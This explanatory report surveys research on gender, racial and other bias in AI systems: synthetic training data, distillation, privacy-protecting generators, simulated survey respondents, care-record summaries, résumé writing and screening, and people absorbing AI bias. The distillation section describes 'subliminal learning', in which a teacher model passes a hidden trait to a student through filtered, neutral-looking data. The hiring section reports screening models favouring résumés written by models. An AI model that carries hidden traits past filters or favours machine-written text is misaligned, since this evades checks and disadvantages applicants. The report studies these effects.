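All the experiments described here were done in laboratories, on models the researchers trained for the purpose, but some advocates already treat the loop as an established fact about systems in use. The Gender Equity Policy Institute's *How AI Fails Women* (2026) lists four mechanisms that it says recur wherever AI systems make decisions about people. One is feedback, in which biased output becomes part of the next model's training data.

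The examples in the report's summary support the other mechanisms better than this one. In one, a lender's pricing model rated women as riskier borrowers than their repayments justified. In another, GPT-4 ranked panic or anxiety higher as a diagnosis when a patient with a blocked lung artery was a woman. Both are serious cases of skewed output, but neither shows the output entering a later model's training data and making that model worse.

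To show that, someone would have to find a deployed model's skewed output in a later model's training data, train the later model with and without it, and compare the results. Outsiders can rarely do even the first step, and training a leading model twice would be extremely expensive. Developers still take the risk seriously. Taori and Hashimoto mention that Google researchers began to watermark the company's machine translations because they worried that their translation model would learn from its own output online.

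Successive commercial models have not consistently become more skewed in the same direction, as they would be expected to if feedback were the main influence. Stable Diffusion 3 Medium produced more images of women than its predecessors did, and Gemini's image generator depicted almost every "person" as a woman when the prompt didn't specify gender. Both came out while generated material was spreading across the web. This does not rule out a feedback effect, but it suggests that the changes developers make between releases can easily outweigh it.

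## Bias in synthetic data made for training and research

Crawlers pick up generated text by accident, but many organisations also make synthetic data on purpose. A hospital may do so because privacy rules stop it from sharing patient records, a bank because it has lent to too few members of a minority to train a model on them, and a market research firm because it wants a thousand opinions without paying a thousand people. A skew in this data should be easier to prevent than one on the open web, because someone chooses the generator, the prompts and the amount. But it is also easy to miss, since people often turn to synthetic data when they have little real data to compare it with.

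Synthetic data made for training and research usually consists of extra training examples, a larger model's answers for a smaller model to imitate, tables of artificial patients or borrowers, or survey answers from simulated people. Some developers also make synthetic data to remove a bias, which sometimes works.

### Generated training examples

Human-written examples are slow and expensive to collect, so developers often have a language model write more examples. Li and colleagues mention a case in which generated text made up over half of the data used to adapt a language model to particular cultures. In their own experiment, they tested how such text changes the way a model treats men and women.

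The researchers started with human-written biographies from *Bias in Bios*, half about men and half about women, with 600 for each of six professions: architect, dentist, nurse, painter, professor and software engineer. They generated more biographies with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a fairly small open model from Meta, and trained the same model on mixtures of human-written and generated biographies. They varied the generated share $\gamma$ from 0 to 50% and used seven kinds of prompt.

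| Type of prompt | Example of what it requests |
|---|---|
| Contextual, single, explicit | A biography of a female professor |
| Contextual, intersectional, explicit | A biography of a 40-year-old male professor influenced by Portuguese culture |
| Contextual, implicit | A biography of someone named João |
| Contrastive, single, explicit | A man and a woman are nurses in the same hospital; a biography of the outstanding one |
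| Contrastive, intersectional, explicit | The same, with an age and a culture for each person |
| Contrastive, implicit | The same, with only a name for each person |
| Neutral | A biography of a professor |

The researchers then gave each trained model three tests. The model had to identify the profession of the person in each of 1,800 real biographies, recommend a salary based on a person's biography, and pick one of eight similarly qualified candidates by name. The eight names included one male and one female name from each of four cultures (Arabic, Chinese, Portuguese and Spanish).

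Accuracy rose on men's biographies and fell on women's with every prompt and every share of generated data. It fell more on women's biographies when the prompts had required Llama to choose between two people. Recommended salaries rose for everyone, but they rose more for men, widening the pay gap, with every prompt except the contrastive one that gave only names. In the hiring test, the models picked candidates with Spanish names more often than before, especially men, and candidates with Arabic names less often.

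Six of the seven prompts state or hint at a person's identity, and three of those also force a ranking, so much of the bias in this experiment came from how the researchers wrote the prompts. Few developers would ask a model to choose the more outstanding of a man and a woman and write that person's biography. The neutral prompt is closer to normal practice, but it did not eliminate the bias, and in the hiring test it produced the largest disparities.

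In the neutral biographies, Llama wrote about women more often than men in most of the professions, including professor and software engineer, and men outnumbered women only among the architects. Anyone who had only counted the women would have expected the data to help them. Li and colleagues blame imbalances in Llama's original training text. Another possibility is that Llama's biographies of women are more alike than real ones, so training on them makes a real woman's biography look less typical of her profession. The researchers found that generated and real biographies usually differed clearly in the model's internal representations, which fits this explanation but does not confirm it.

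The direction of the bias depends on the model. Four sizes of Qwen3, from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, behaved like Llama, and the pay gap generally widened as the models got larger. But a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model shifted in favour of women. So did GPT-4o-mini in a larger test, where the researchers replaced half of 89,600 real biographies with generated ones. Recommended salaries fell for men and rose for women, and the model chose men less often. Li and colleagues suspect that OpenAI's tuning for fairness caused this. If so, a model trained on its own output picks up whatever leaning it already has, including one that its developer introduced as a correction. (With Llama, repeating the process over several rounds widened the pay gap further.)

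In a separate experiment on culture, researchers trained Llama on data that included answers to opinion questions it had written as a person from one of the four cultures. When 10 or 20% of the answers were generated, the model generally got better at detecting spam, vulgar language and hate speech. But it also became less fair, getting worse at detecting misogyny, homophobia and insults, and these declines grew with the share of generated answers. A developer who tested only the first three tasks would have missed these declines.

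Li and colleagues tried three remedies, none of which worked in every setting. The first was a warning before each generated text that it might contain bias. The second, masking, replaced names and gendered words with neutral ones or a blank. The third added a penalty during training that pulled the model's representations of generated and real text together. The warning worked best for classifying biographies, and the penalty worked best for salaries and hiring. Masking was generally weaker for gender, which one might expect because De-Arteaga and colleagues had shown that a classifier can often guess a person's gender without names or pronouns.

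### Traits that pass from teacher to student

In *distillation*, a developer trains one model, the student, on the answers of another, the teacher. This can give a small model that is cheap to run some of a large model's abilities. The student may also reproduce the teacher's biases, and a developer can try to prevent this by deleting biased answers from the training data.

Cloud and colleagues found in 2025 that removing visible references to a trait from synthetic data may not stop a student model from learning it. They told a teacher model that it loved owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They then removed anything that visibly referred to the trait and trained a student model on the numbers. When asked about its favourite animal, the student showed the teacher's preference for owls. They named this effect *subliminal learning* and found that it also occurs when the teacher produces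 computer code or written-out reasoning.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. An instruction to love owls shifts the teacher model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, in a consistent direction. That shift slightly changes which digits the teacher writes. A student that began as a copy of the same model can reproduce those digits by learning the same shift, which also gives it the preference for owls. When the researchers removed the shift from the teacher, almost none of the trait reached the student.

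This explains why the teacher and student usually need to share a starting model, since another model represents owls differently. However, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) report in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* that Draganov and colleagues found a trait can pass between different models if the teacher's answers cover a broad range of subjects.

The trait also has to correspond to a strong direction inside the model. Blank and colleagues tested preferences for 16 animals, and those for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs did not transfer in Qwen2.5. In open models, the effect appears when a developer uses LoRA, a popular method that saves computing power by training a small set of added weights, but not when training adjusts the whole model. The effect also depends on an adaptive optimiser, a standard type of training algorithm that scales each weight's adjustments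 separately.

Even then, the effect can mostly disappear without the system prompt (the standing instruction that comes before a conversation) used in training. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a student model on numbers from a teacher model that favoured wolves. The student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers about favourite animals when it had the same system prompt as in training, but in only 12.9% when it had none. The rate before this training was 8.9%.

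Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is an artefact of LoRA and an unstable way for a trait to spread. This conclusion may be too strong, because Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. They trained both models through OpenAI's service, and OpenAI does not disclose how that service adjusts a model.

These experiments mostly concern favourite animals, emotions and writing styles. Hu and colleagues also cite work in which attitudes towards political figures passed from teacher to student, which is closer to prejudice. None of these three studies tested a bias about gender or race, so it is unknown whether a teacher that undervalues women could pass this on through neutral-looking answers. However, *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that filtering data by its meaning may not control which traits a student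 inherits. Developers who remove every sexist sentence from the data therefore still need to test the student for bias.

### Artificial patient and credit records

Organizations such as NHS England and the US Census Bureau have promoted artificial records for sharing data without exposing anyone. A generator learns the patterns in a real table, such as how age and sex relate to diagnoses, and produces new rows that follow them.

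A synthetic data generator learns the patterns of small groups worst because it has the fewest examples of them. Suppose 500 patients test positive for an illness, 450 from a majority group and 50 from a minority. In the majority group, 405 patients (90%) are actually ill, compared with 25 (50%) in the minority. A simple generator may learn that illness depends on the test result but miss that it also depends on the group. Since 430 of the 500 patients are ill, it would then label 86% of the synthetic patients who test positive as ill in both groups. That rate is 4 percentage points too low for the majority and 36 points too high for the minority, so a model trained on these records would overdiagnose the minority.

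A group can also disappear from synthetic data entirely. In *Robin Hood and Matthew Effects*, Ganev, Oprisanu and De Cristofaro (2021) tested a generator called PATE-GAN on handwritten digits after removing nine tenths of the 8s, and the generator produced no 8s.

Synthetic data is not automatically private, because a generator can memorise real records. Van Breugel and van der Schaar cite studies in which attackers were better at working out whether someone was in the original data if that person was unusual. Minorities may therefore have the greatest need for privacy protection, although the standard method also distorts their data more than other people's.

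That protection is *differential privacy*, which limits how much any one person can affect the result. A procedure $\mathcal{A}$ satisfies it at level $\epsilon$ if, for any two tables $D_1$ and $D_2$ that differ in one record and any set $S$ of possible results,

$$\Pr[\mathcal{A}(D_1)\in S] \le e^{\epsilon}\,\Pr[\mathcal{A}(D_2)\in S].$$

A smaller $\epsilon$ means more privacy. At $\epsilon = 0.1$, adding or removing one person can raise the probability of any result by at most about 11%. One way to achieve this is to add random noise to every count in the table before drawing new records. At $\epsilon = 0.1$, the noise changes a simple count by about 10 people on average, up or down, however large the group is. This invented example adds the same noise (−9 and +7) to the counts for a group of 1,000 patients and a group of 10.

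| Group | Recovered | Did not recover | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large, real | 800 | 200 | 80% |
| Large, with noise | 791 | 207 | 79% |
| Small, real | 8 | 2 | 80% |
| Small, with noise | 0 | 9 | 0% |

The software changed the small group's count of recovered patients from −1 to 0 because a table cannot contain a negative number of patients. As a result, none of the group's members recover, although most did in the original data. Someone who checked only group sizes would miss this because the group is still almost the right size.

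Changing negative counts to zero also makes small groups larger on average, because it limits downward errors but not upward ones. With this much noise, a combination of characteristics that no real patient has would receive five artificial patients on average.

Ganev and colleagues found this inflation in practice. They fitted three privacy-protecting generators to several datasets, including 49,983 hospital stays in Texas and a table of incomes from the 1994 US census. PrivBayes, which adds noise to counts in roughly this way, made the groups more equal in size as privacy increased, which the researchers call a "Robin Hood effect". PATE-GAN had the opposite "Matthew effect", making small groups smaller and large groups larger. When one sex made up less than a quarter of the Texas patients, PATE-GAN generated almost no patients of that sex at nearly every privacy level.

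The researchers then trained classifiers on the synthetic records and tested them on real ones. In the hospital data, the classifiers predicted whether a patient would stay for a week or longer. Accuracy usually fell for everyone, but more for the smaller group, even when PrivBayes had increased that group's share. At strong privacy levels, PATE-GAN also created a link between sex and the outcome, although the researchers had balanced the real data to remove any such link.

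A test by three Mastercard researchers shows how a smaller gap can mislead. In *Transitioning from Real to Synthetic Data*, Gupta, Bhatt and Pandey (2021) used the same census table to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year, a task similar to some credit decisions. They did not give the model each person's sex. In the test data, 30.6% of men and 11.3% of women actually earned that much.

| Training data | Equal opportunity gap | Men predicted to be high earners | Women predicted to be high earners |
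|---|---|---|---|
| Real records | 9 points | 27.7% | 9.5% |
| CTGAN | 4 points | 9.6% | 4.7% |
| Gaussian copula | 7 points | 17.3% | 4.1% |
| CopulaGAN | 1 point | 4.0% | 3.3% |
| PATE-GAN (private) | 39 points | 62.4% | 17.8% |

Gupta and colleagues conclude that artificial records with weaker links between their columns lead to fairer models, and CopulaGAN's records produced by far the smallest gap between the sexes. But the model trained on them labelled only 305 men as high earners, so it found at most 13% of the 2,346 who were. The gap was small because the model missed almost all high earners of both sexes. A lender that used it would turn down good applicants of both sexes, which few people would consider fair.

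The PATE-GAN result agrees with what Ganev and colleagues found. All of these generators are several years old, and newer ones may reproduce small groups more accurately. But any generator that hides each individual's influence, old or new, must hide more of a group of ten people than of a group of a thousand.

### Simulated survey respondents

A researcher can also describe a person to a language model, for example a 40-year-old Black woman, and have it answer a questionnaire as her. The answers cost almost nothing and can resemble real ones. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) cites a study of 57 surveys about personal care products, with 9,300 human responses. The simulated consumers reproduced the human ranking of the products about 90% as well as a repeat of the human survey would have. The paper also mentions a review of 25 studies that had mixed results, with some studies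 finding that models distort particular groups.

An accurate average can hide that kind of distortion. In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (2024), Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson argue that language models often learn about a group from outsiders. People rarely mention their own race or disability when they write online, and when a text mentions "a blind person", the writer may well be sighted. A model told to answer as a blind person may therefore draw on what sighted people imagine about blind people.

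To test this, the researchers recruited 3,200 people in the United States and studied 16 identities based on race, gender, age and disability. Members of each group answered questions for themselves, and outsiders answered as they imagined a member would. The researchers also had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two small open models answer the same questions in the role of a member of each group, 100 times per question. They then used six measures to see whether the models' answers were closer to the members' or the outsiders'.

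One question was what it is like to be a member of the group in American society today. Four models and six measures gave 24 comparisons for each group. The models' answers were significantly closer to outsiders' imitations than to members' own answers in 18 comparisons for people with impaired vision, 16 for non-binary people and 23 for White people. The result for White people may be due to the fact that they seldom remark on their own race, while others do. On political questions, the models' answers were again closer to the outsiders' for people with impaired vision and non-binary people, but mostly not for White people. In one answer about immigration, written as a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 mentioned "not being able to fully see the images of crowds at the border".

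The effect did not appear when the task was to label text, such as judging whether a message was offensive. The answers depended little on identity in these tasks, so Wang and colleagues consider this use less harmful.

The models' answers also varied less than those of real group members, for nearly every group and measure. When the researchers sorted each answer into one of five categories, 100 answers from GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 usually covered only three. When asked to answer as non-binary people, the models repeatedly produced complaints that others ignored their pronouns, while one real participant explained that they used both "he" and "they". Raising the temperature to 1.4 made GPT-4 write nonsense, and its answers still varied less in meaning than people's.

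A company that tests a product on 1,000 simulated blind users may get 1,000 answers based on the same stereotype. The usual margin of error for a sample of that size, about 3 percentage points, would give false confidence because it measures chance variation, not whether the answers resemble those of blind people.

Small changes to the prompt can help. Using names common in a group, such as Darnell Pierre, often produced answers closer to those of real Black men and women than using the label "Black man" or "Black woman" did. Researchers who only want a wide range of answers, for example to anticipate how an app could go wrong, can describe people by their hobbies or political views instead. With GPT-4, this produced at least as much variety as race or gender did, without greetings like "Hey girl!" for a Black woman and "Hey buddy" for a White man.

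Wang and colleagues ran their models in the summer of 2023, but later work finds similar problems. In *Quantifying Risk of Epistemic Harm from the Use of AI Surrogates*, Khan, Sivakumar and colleagues compared how five open models and 193 people rated 50 groups, such as Black transgender women. The models rated marginalised groups more negatively than people did and privileged ones more positively, so a psychologist who used them to study prejudice would overestimate it. Tan and colleagues, in *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026), found that simulated answers for Singapore were more accurate for young, male, Chinese and Christian people, and much less accurate for Malay people aged 35 to 44.

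*Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) reports that training the model on survey results or basing each simulated person on an interview brings simulated people closer to real ones. Both methods require answers from real people, which simulation was supposed to make unnecessary. If those people underrepresent a group, the simulation probably will too.

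### Synthetic data that narrows a gap

Synthetic data can also reduce bias. Suppose a hospital has 950 photographs of a skin disease on light skin and 50 on dark skin. A classifier that gets only the dark-skinned patients wrong is still 95% accurate, so training does little to correct these errors. If the hospital adds 900 generated photographs of the disease on dark skin, the same failure lowers the accuracy to 50%.

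Ktena and colleagues tested this approach in *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts* (2024). They added generated images to real tissue images, chest X-rays and skin photographs. Diagnosis improved for underrepresented groups, especially on images from different settings than the training data. Van Breugel and van der Schaar also cite several studies in which generated data improved predictions for small subgroups.

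This works even though the generator was trained only on the real data. One explanation is that it can combine what it learned from different images, for example by putting a rash found on light skin onto dark skin. Van Breugel and van der Schaar suggest that more examples, even imperfect ones, make it harder for a classifier to memorise the few real cases. But if the disease looks different on dark skin, the combined image will be wrong, and the classifier will learn to look for a sign that real patients don't have.

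Generated examples are most likely to help when the data includes few people from a group but enough for the generator to learn how its members differ. They will not correct wrong labels. If doctors often missed a disease in women, the records list some sick women as healthy, and a generator trained on them will produce more records with the same error.

It also matters what the developer balances. When Gupta and colleagues trained a model on equal numbers of high and low earners, without changing the balance of men and women, the equal opportunity gap rose from 9 to 20 points. A model trained on Llama's neutral biographies was still less accurate on real women, even though women were the majority in most professions in those biographies. The developer has to test the model on enough real members of the group to detect a difference.

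### Data that looks fair can train an unfair model

A publisher can also try to remove a link between group and outcome from a table before releasing it. Van Breugel and van der Schaar show how this can fail, using an abstract example that can easily be adapted to loans.

Suppose a city has two equally large groups of loan applicants, A and B. In group A, 80% live in the north of the city and the rest in the south, and in group B it is the other way round. 90% of applicants in the north repay their loans, compared with 60% in the south. To make the data fair, its publisher copies every record but assigns each person to a group at random, so the group column is no longer related to any other column. A bank then trains a model on the copy, and the model learns to approve everyone from the north.

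| | Synthetic records | Real applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Approved in group A | 50% | 80% |
| Approved in group B | 50% | 20% |
| Equal opportunity gap | 0 points | 58 points |

On the synthetic records, the model seems perfectly fair. With real applicants, it approves members of group A four times as often as members of group B. Among people who would repay, it approves 86% of those in group A and 27% of those in group B. The publisher broke the link between group and address in the synthetic table, but the two are still linked among real applicants.

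A better method would change the addresses or the repayments as well. Van Breugel and colleagues developed a generator called DECAF that uses a map of which columns influence which others. It guarantees that the best possible model trained on its data will be fair by a chosen definition, but the publisher has to know where and how others will use that model, which is often impossible. DECAF can also make predictions less accurate, because an address helps to predict repayment in this example, and people may disagree about whether a bank should be allowed to use it.

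The bank could have found the problem by testing its model on real applicants. But if the synthetic data was made to protect privacy, the bank may have no access to real records that show each applicant's group. Van Breugel and van der Schaar propose a clearing house that would keep the real data and run such tests for outsiders. It would have to verify its users, limit the number of tests and make some of the results less exact, because enough exact results about a small group would reveal the people in it.

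## How generated content shifts decisions about people

Generated content can also affect a decision directly, for example when a social worker reads a generated summary before deciding how much help someone needs, or when a screening program ranks a résumé that a chatbot wrote. People who see a model's pictures or follow its advice may also gradually come to share its bias. Researchers have tested each of these possibilities, mostly in experiments where nobody's care or job was at stake.

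### A model writes the record

Care organisations in the UK and the US use language models to turn recorded conversations into notes and to summarise long case files. Summaries can save a lot of time because a file may cover decades, but someone who reads only the summary cannot see what it leaves out.

*Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025) tested whether such summaries change with a person's sex. The London School of Economics study used real descriptions of older people's needs from one London local authority's records. Llama 3 rewrote each description with the sex changed, so that an 87-year-old woman with reduced mobility became an 87-year-old man with the same condition. This is a *paired test*, which changes only a person's group and compares the results. Rickman excluded notes that would not make sense after the swap, such as those mentioning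 a mastectomy, and pairs whose sentences no longer matched in length, which left 617 pairs.

Four models then summarised both versions of each note at six length settings, producing 29,616 summaries. Llama 3 and Google's Gemma were open models from 2024, and BART and T5 dated from 2019. Gemma's summaries differed most between the sexes.

| Words in Gemma's summaries | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| All terms for physical health | 14,391 | 15,065 |
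| All terms for mental health | 3,351 | 3,623 |
| "disabled" | 1 | 18 |
| "unable" | 276 | 373 |
| "complex" | 105 | 167 |
| "despite" | 753 | 478 |
| "text" | 5,042 | 2,726 |

Gemma often began a woman's summary by describing the document ("The text describes Mrs Smith's care needs") and a man's by describing the man ("Mr Smith has care needs"), which is why the word "text" is so common. In one pair, Gemma described an 84-year-old man as living alone with a complex medical history, poor mobility and no care package. It described a woman with the same notes as independent "despite her limitations". In another pair, Gemma named the man's delirium, chest infection and Covid-19 but referred to the same conditions in the woman as "health complications".

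Gemma left these conditions out of the women's summaries and did not invent them for the men. Rickman searched all four models' summaries for 54 medical terms and found only 18 cases in which a summary included a diagnosis that was not in the original note.

The overall difference is smaller than the examples suggest. Gemma used about 5% more physical health terms and 8% more mental health terms for men than for women. These totals include six summaries of every note, so the simple significance test used on them overstates how certain the result is. The individual words had to pass a second test that accounted for which note they came from.

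The older models differed on fewer words, but some of their differences were crude. In one pair, T5 described the man as "fine" and the woman as "dishevelled", with dirty clothes. Llama 3 showed no significant difference on any measure. This would be an unusually good result for a medical language model, since *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models* reports that 15 of the 16 studies that looked for gender bias found it. However, Llama 3 had also prepared the notes for all four models, which may have helped it summarise them consistently. The result also may not hold for other tasks, as Rickman cites a study of Wikipedia-based summaries in which Llama 3 showed more gender bias.

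Local authorities allocate care according to need, so a summary that plays down a woman's illnesses could mean she waits longer or gets less help. But Rickman measured the summaries, not the care people received. A care manager usually also meets the person, which should correct some first impressions, though Rickman doubts it would correct all of them. The notes were also short, 500 words at most, and came from one part of London.

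### ChatGPT writes and rates résumés

A model that writes a résumé from a name and a job title has to make up the rest. In *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025) had ChatGPT (GPT-4o mini) write nearly 40,000 résumés in June 2024. Most of the prompts gave one of 54 occupations and one of 32 names. Half the names were women's, and the researchers had matched them with the men's for popularity, ethnicity and apparent age.

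The women in these résumés were on average 1.6 years younger than the men, had graduated 1.3 years more recently and had 0.9 years less relevant experience. US census figures show no systematic age difference between women and men at work, so the age gap in the résumés does not reflect the real workforce. ChatGPT made the women younger and the men older than the candidates in résumés it wrote without being given a name.

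The researchers then had ChatGPT score every résumé from 1 to 100. Older applicants scored higher, and age helped men more than women, although women scored higher than men among the youngest applicants. The extra benefit for men was statistically clear but small, at 0.04 points per year of age, or 1.2 points over 30 years. A one-point difference could still decide who gets an interview if an employer ranks hundreds of applicants whose scores are nearly all in the 90s.

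How the résumés are written may matter more than how they are scored. Even a neutral judge who rewards experience would tend to score the women lower, because ChatGPT gave them less experience. An applicant who enters her own dates avoids this problem. The risk is greater for someone who asks for a sample résumé and only adjusts it, or for a developer who generates résumés to train or test a screening program.

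### A model reads what a model wrote

Many applicants now use chatbots to write their résumés, and many employers use similar models to sort them. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, tested whether a model favours its own writing. They used 2,245 résumés that people had written before chatbots became common. Several models each wrote a new opening summary for each résumé, based on the rest of its text. Each model then saw only its own summary and the person's, and picked the stronger one.

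The researchers scored each model by subtracting the share of pairs in which it picked the human summary from the share in which it picked its own. After adjusting for writing quality, they found that the five largest models scored between 67% and 82%. GPT-4o scored highest, and at 82% it would pick its own summary in 91 of 100 pairs and the human one in nine. Smaller models had weaker preferences for their own summaries, and the smallest had none.

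Adjusting for quality is difficult because a chatbot's summary may be better than the human one. Xu and colleagues controlled for measurable features such as length, tone and word choice. They also asked 18 people to judge pairs of summaries without knowing who had written them. All three models in this check tended to choose their own summary even when people preferred the human one, but the check was small, with each person judging only 30 pairs. In another version of the experiment, the models polished the human summary instead of writing a new one, and the preference was usually weaker but did not disappear.

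It is less clear that the models favoured their own writing in particular. The experiment also had them choose between their own summary and another model's. After adjustment for quality, DeepSeek-V3 favoured its own summaries by 12 to 15.5 points, Llama 3.3 showed little preference, and GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek's summaries to its own. None of these preferences was statistically significant when human judgements were the standard of quality. The experiment did not have models choose between a human summary and one by a different model. Much of the effect may therefore be a general preference for the way chatbots write, in which case an applicant could benefit from using almost any of them.

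To estimate the effect on applicants, the researchers simulated shortlisting in 24 occupations. In each round, five candidates each entered two versions of their résumé, one with a summary they wrote themselves and one with a summary written by the screening model. The model shortlisted four of the ten résumés for interview, so a neutral model would pick two of each kind on average. The paper reports that candidates who used the screening model were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted, with the largest advantage in fields such as sales and accounting and the smallest in fields such as agriculture. Elsewhere the paper uses "more likely" for a difference in percentage points. If it does so here, the 60% figure means that an average of about 3.5 of the four places went to résumés with the model's summaries.

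Instructing the model to ignore whether a human or an AI had written the résumé reduced the preference. So did taking a majority vote among the model and two much smaller ones.

| Preference for own summary over the human one | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 82% | 79% | 72% |
| Instruction to ignore the source | 61% | 30% | 60% |
| Majority vote | 30% | 23% | 29% |

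The vote may be less useful than the lower preference score makes it look. Replacing the two small models with coin flips would also halve the preference, because the flips would sometimes outvote the large model at random. The lower score does not show whether the panel still picks good candidates, which an employer would need to know.

People who write their own résumés are most clearly disadvantaged, along with anyone whose chatbot writes in a style that the employer's model rates lower. Xu and colleagues did not compare demographic groups, but a bias towards a writing tool can disadvantage a group that uses the tool less. Suppose a screening model shortlists 40% of applicants who used it to write their résumés and 25% of equally qualified applicants who did not. If 70% of one group and 30% of another used it, the groups' shortlisting rates are 35.5% and 29.5%. The second rate is 83% of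 the first, so a test based on the 80% rule would miss the problem.

It is unknown which groups would lose in practice. Xu and colleagues worry about people with less access to these tools. But people who apply for jobs in their second language may use chatbots more than native speakers do, and so could gain.

### People learn from a model's answers and pictures

People who work with a biased model may become more biased themselves. Glickman and Sharot (2024) studied this in experiments with 1,401 participants, reported in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*.

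In the first experiment, 50 people saw sets of 12 faces for half a second each and judged whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were sadder, but people called 53% of all sets sad. The researchers trained an image classifier on these answers, and it called 65% of new sets sad. The classifier exaggerated the bias because the answers were inconsistent. When the researchers trained it on random answers of which 53% were "sad", it answered "sad" every time. Because the faces had no relation to the random answers, the more common answer was always the best guess, as in Taori and Hashimoto's example of nurses and doctors.

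Another 50 people then did the same task, but saw the classifier's answer after giving their own and could change their minds. Before they saw any of the classifier's answers, they called 49.9% of the sets sad. By the last of six rounds, 61.4% of their initial answers, given before they saw the classifier's answer for that set, were "sad". People who saw other people's answers instead did not develop this bias.

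The bias also depended on whether participants thought the answers came from a person or an AI. When the researchers told participants that the classifier's answers came from a person, the bias still grew, but only to 55.3%. It reached 54.6% when participants saw human answers that they believed came from an AI. Glickman and Sharot describe the process as a feedback loop, but their experiment covers only one pass from people to a model and on to other people.

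In a separate task, people estimated how many dots on a screen were moving to the right. An accurate algorithm made their estimates more accurate, and a biased one made them more biased to a similar degree. Participants felt the accurate algorithm had influenced them more, so people may not notice when they are picking up a bias.

The experiment closest to everyday use had 100 participants, seemingly including the control group. In each trial, they saw six faces, a man and a woman from each of three racial groups, and picked the person most likely to be a financial manager. Next, the control group looked at abstract patterns, while the others repeatedly saw Stable Diffusion's pictures of financial managers, three at a time for a second and a half. White men made up 85% of these pictures, while men of all races together hold only 44.3% of such jobs in the United States. The participants then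 repeated the first task.

| Person chosen | Before generated pictures | After | Control group, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White man | 32.4% | 38.2% | 28.4% | 27.3% |
| Asian woman | 20.2% | 17.1% | 20.5% | 19.7% |
| White woman | 14.9% | 14.4% | 15.6% | 15.4% |
| Asian man | 14.7% | 14.6% | 12.0% | 11.2% |
| Black woman | 11.1% | 10.1% | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| Black man | 6.6% | 5.6% | 8.8% | 9.3% |

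White men's share of the choices rose by almost six points, and more than half of that gain came from Asian women's share. The change was significantly larger than in the control group, but the size of the difference is uncertain, with a confidence interval of 1 to 13 points. In the control group, which saw only abstract patterns, Black women's share rose by 2.5 points, which gives an idea of how much such choices vary by chance. A follow-up experiment with a slightly different task had similar results.

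The participants judged who was *likely* to have the job, not who should get it. Participants who took the pictures as evidence about financial managers would have had good reason to change their answers. The researchers also did not test how long the effect lasts. Even so, a few minutes of looking at images from a widely used generator changed what people expected a financial manager to look like.

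Guilbeault and colleagues found a related effect with pictures from Google Images, in an experiment with 459 people in the United States. Participants searched for a picture of someone in an occupation, uploaded it and estimated the average age of people in that occupation. Those who uploaded a picture of a woman guessed 5.5 years lower than those who uploaded a picture of a man for the same occupation. Participants chose the pictures themselves, so some of this difference may reflect what they already believed. Compared with people who searched for unrelated things such as apples, those who uploaded a picture of a woman guessed 1.75 years lower, and those who uploaded a picture of a man guessed 0.64 years higher.

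### Reviewers follow biased recommendations

Employers often rely on a person to catch a hiring tool's mistakes. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, cite a 2024 survey in which only 21% of companies rejected applicants without human review. They tested this safeguard with 528 people recruited online.

Each participant saw five résumés for a job and had four minutes to pick three people to interview. Two of the candidates were White men and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men, all four about equally qualified. The fifth was clearly unqualified, and the researchers discarded the answers of anyone who picked him. ChatGPT had written the work histories, and names and student societies indicated race. The researchers removed the employment dates because the people who checked the résumés in advance had used them to judge quality. (A missing year of experience, as in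 ChatGPT's résumés for women, is therefore something that readers may well hold against an applicant.)

The researchers simulated the AI recommendations so that they could control the bias. At the moderate level, the simulated AI favoured White candidates as often as three real language models had, or favoured the other candidates at the same rate. At the severe level, it recommended only White candidates or only the others. Because participants had to pick three people, they always chose either one or two White men. The table shows how often they chose two.

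| Recommendations | High-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Only White candidates | 90% | 85% |
| Mostly White candidates | 75% | 70% |
| Both groups equally | 49% | 54% |
| None | 49% | 41% |
| Mostly other candidates | 25% | 23% |
| Only other candidates | 9% | 14% |

Without recommendations, participants did not significantly favour either group. With moderately biased ones, they chose White majorities about as often as the simulated AI recommended White candidates. They resisted only the severe bias, and only slightly. The 90% figure means that each White candidate had about a 95% chance of an interview and each equally qualified non-White candidate about 55%. It does not mean that 90% of those picked were White.

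People who thought little of the recommendations still followed them in some conditions. When only non-White candidates were recommended for high-status jobs, participants who rated the recommendations as poor were 44.6 percentage points less likely to choose a majority of White candidates. Some participants first took an implicit association test, which measures how quickly a person links a racial group with high or low status. They tended to choose candidates who did not fit the stereotype up to 13% more often, but no individual comparison was statistically significant.

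Because the candidates were equally good, recruiters could follow the AI without choosing a worse one, which made it a reasonable way to break a tie under time pressure. They might resist more if the AI passed over someone who was clearly better. The study also covered only men, and the researchers discarded about a third of the answers, more than half of them because of a mistake in how often the simulated AI recommended candidates. Still, many real hiring decisions are between people who look about equally good on paper, and biased advice would have the most influence on those decisions.

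### Errors that remain when the AI is gone

An employer or hospital can switch off a system it finds to be biased, but its staff may already have learned the bias. Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, tested this with an invented disease. Participants looked at images of tissue made up of dark and light cells and diagnosed the disease according to which colour was more common. Some also saw the diagnosis of a supposed AI. In the first two experiments, the AI was right for 50 of 60 images and wrong for the other ten, in which one particular colour had a 60 to 40 majority.

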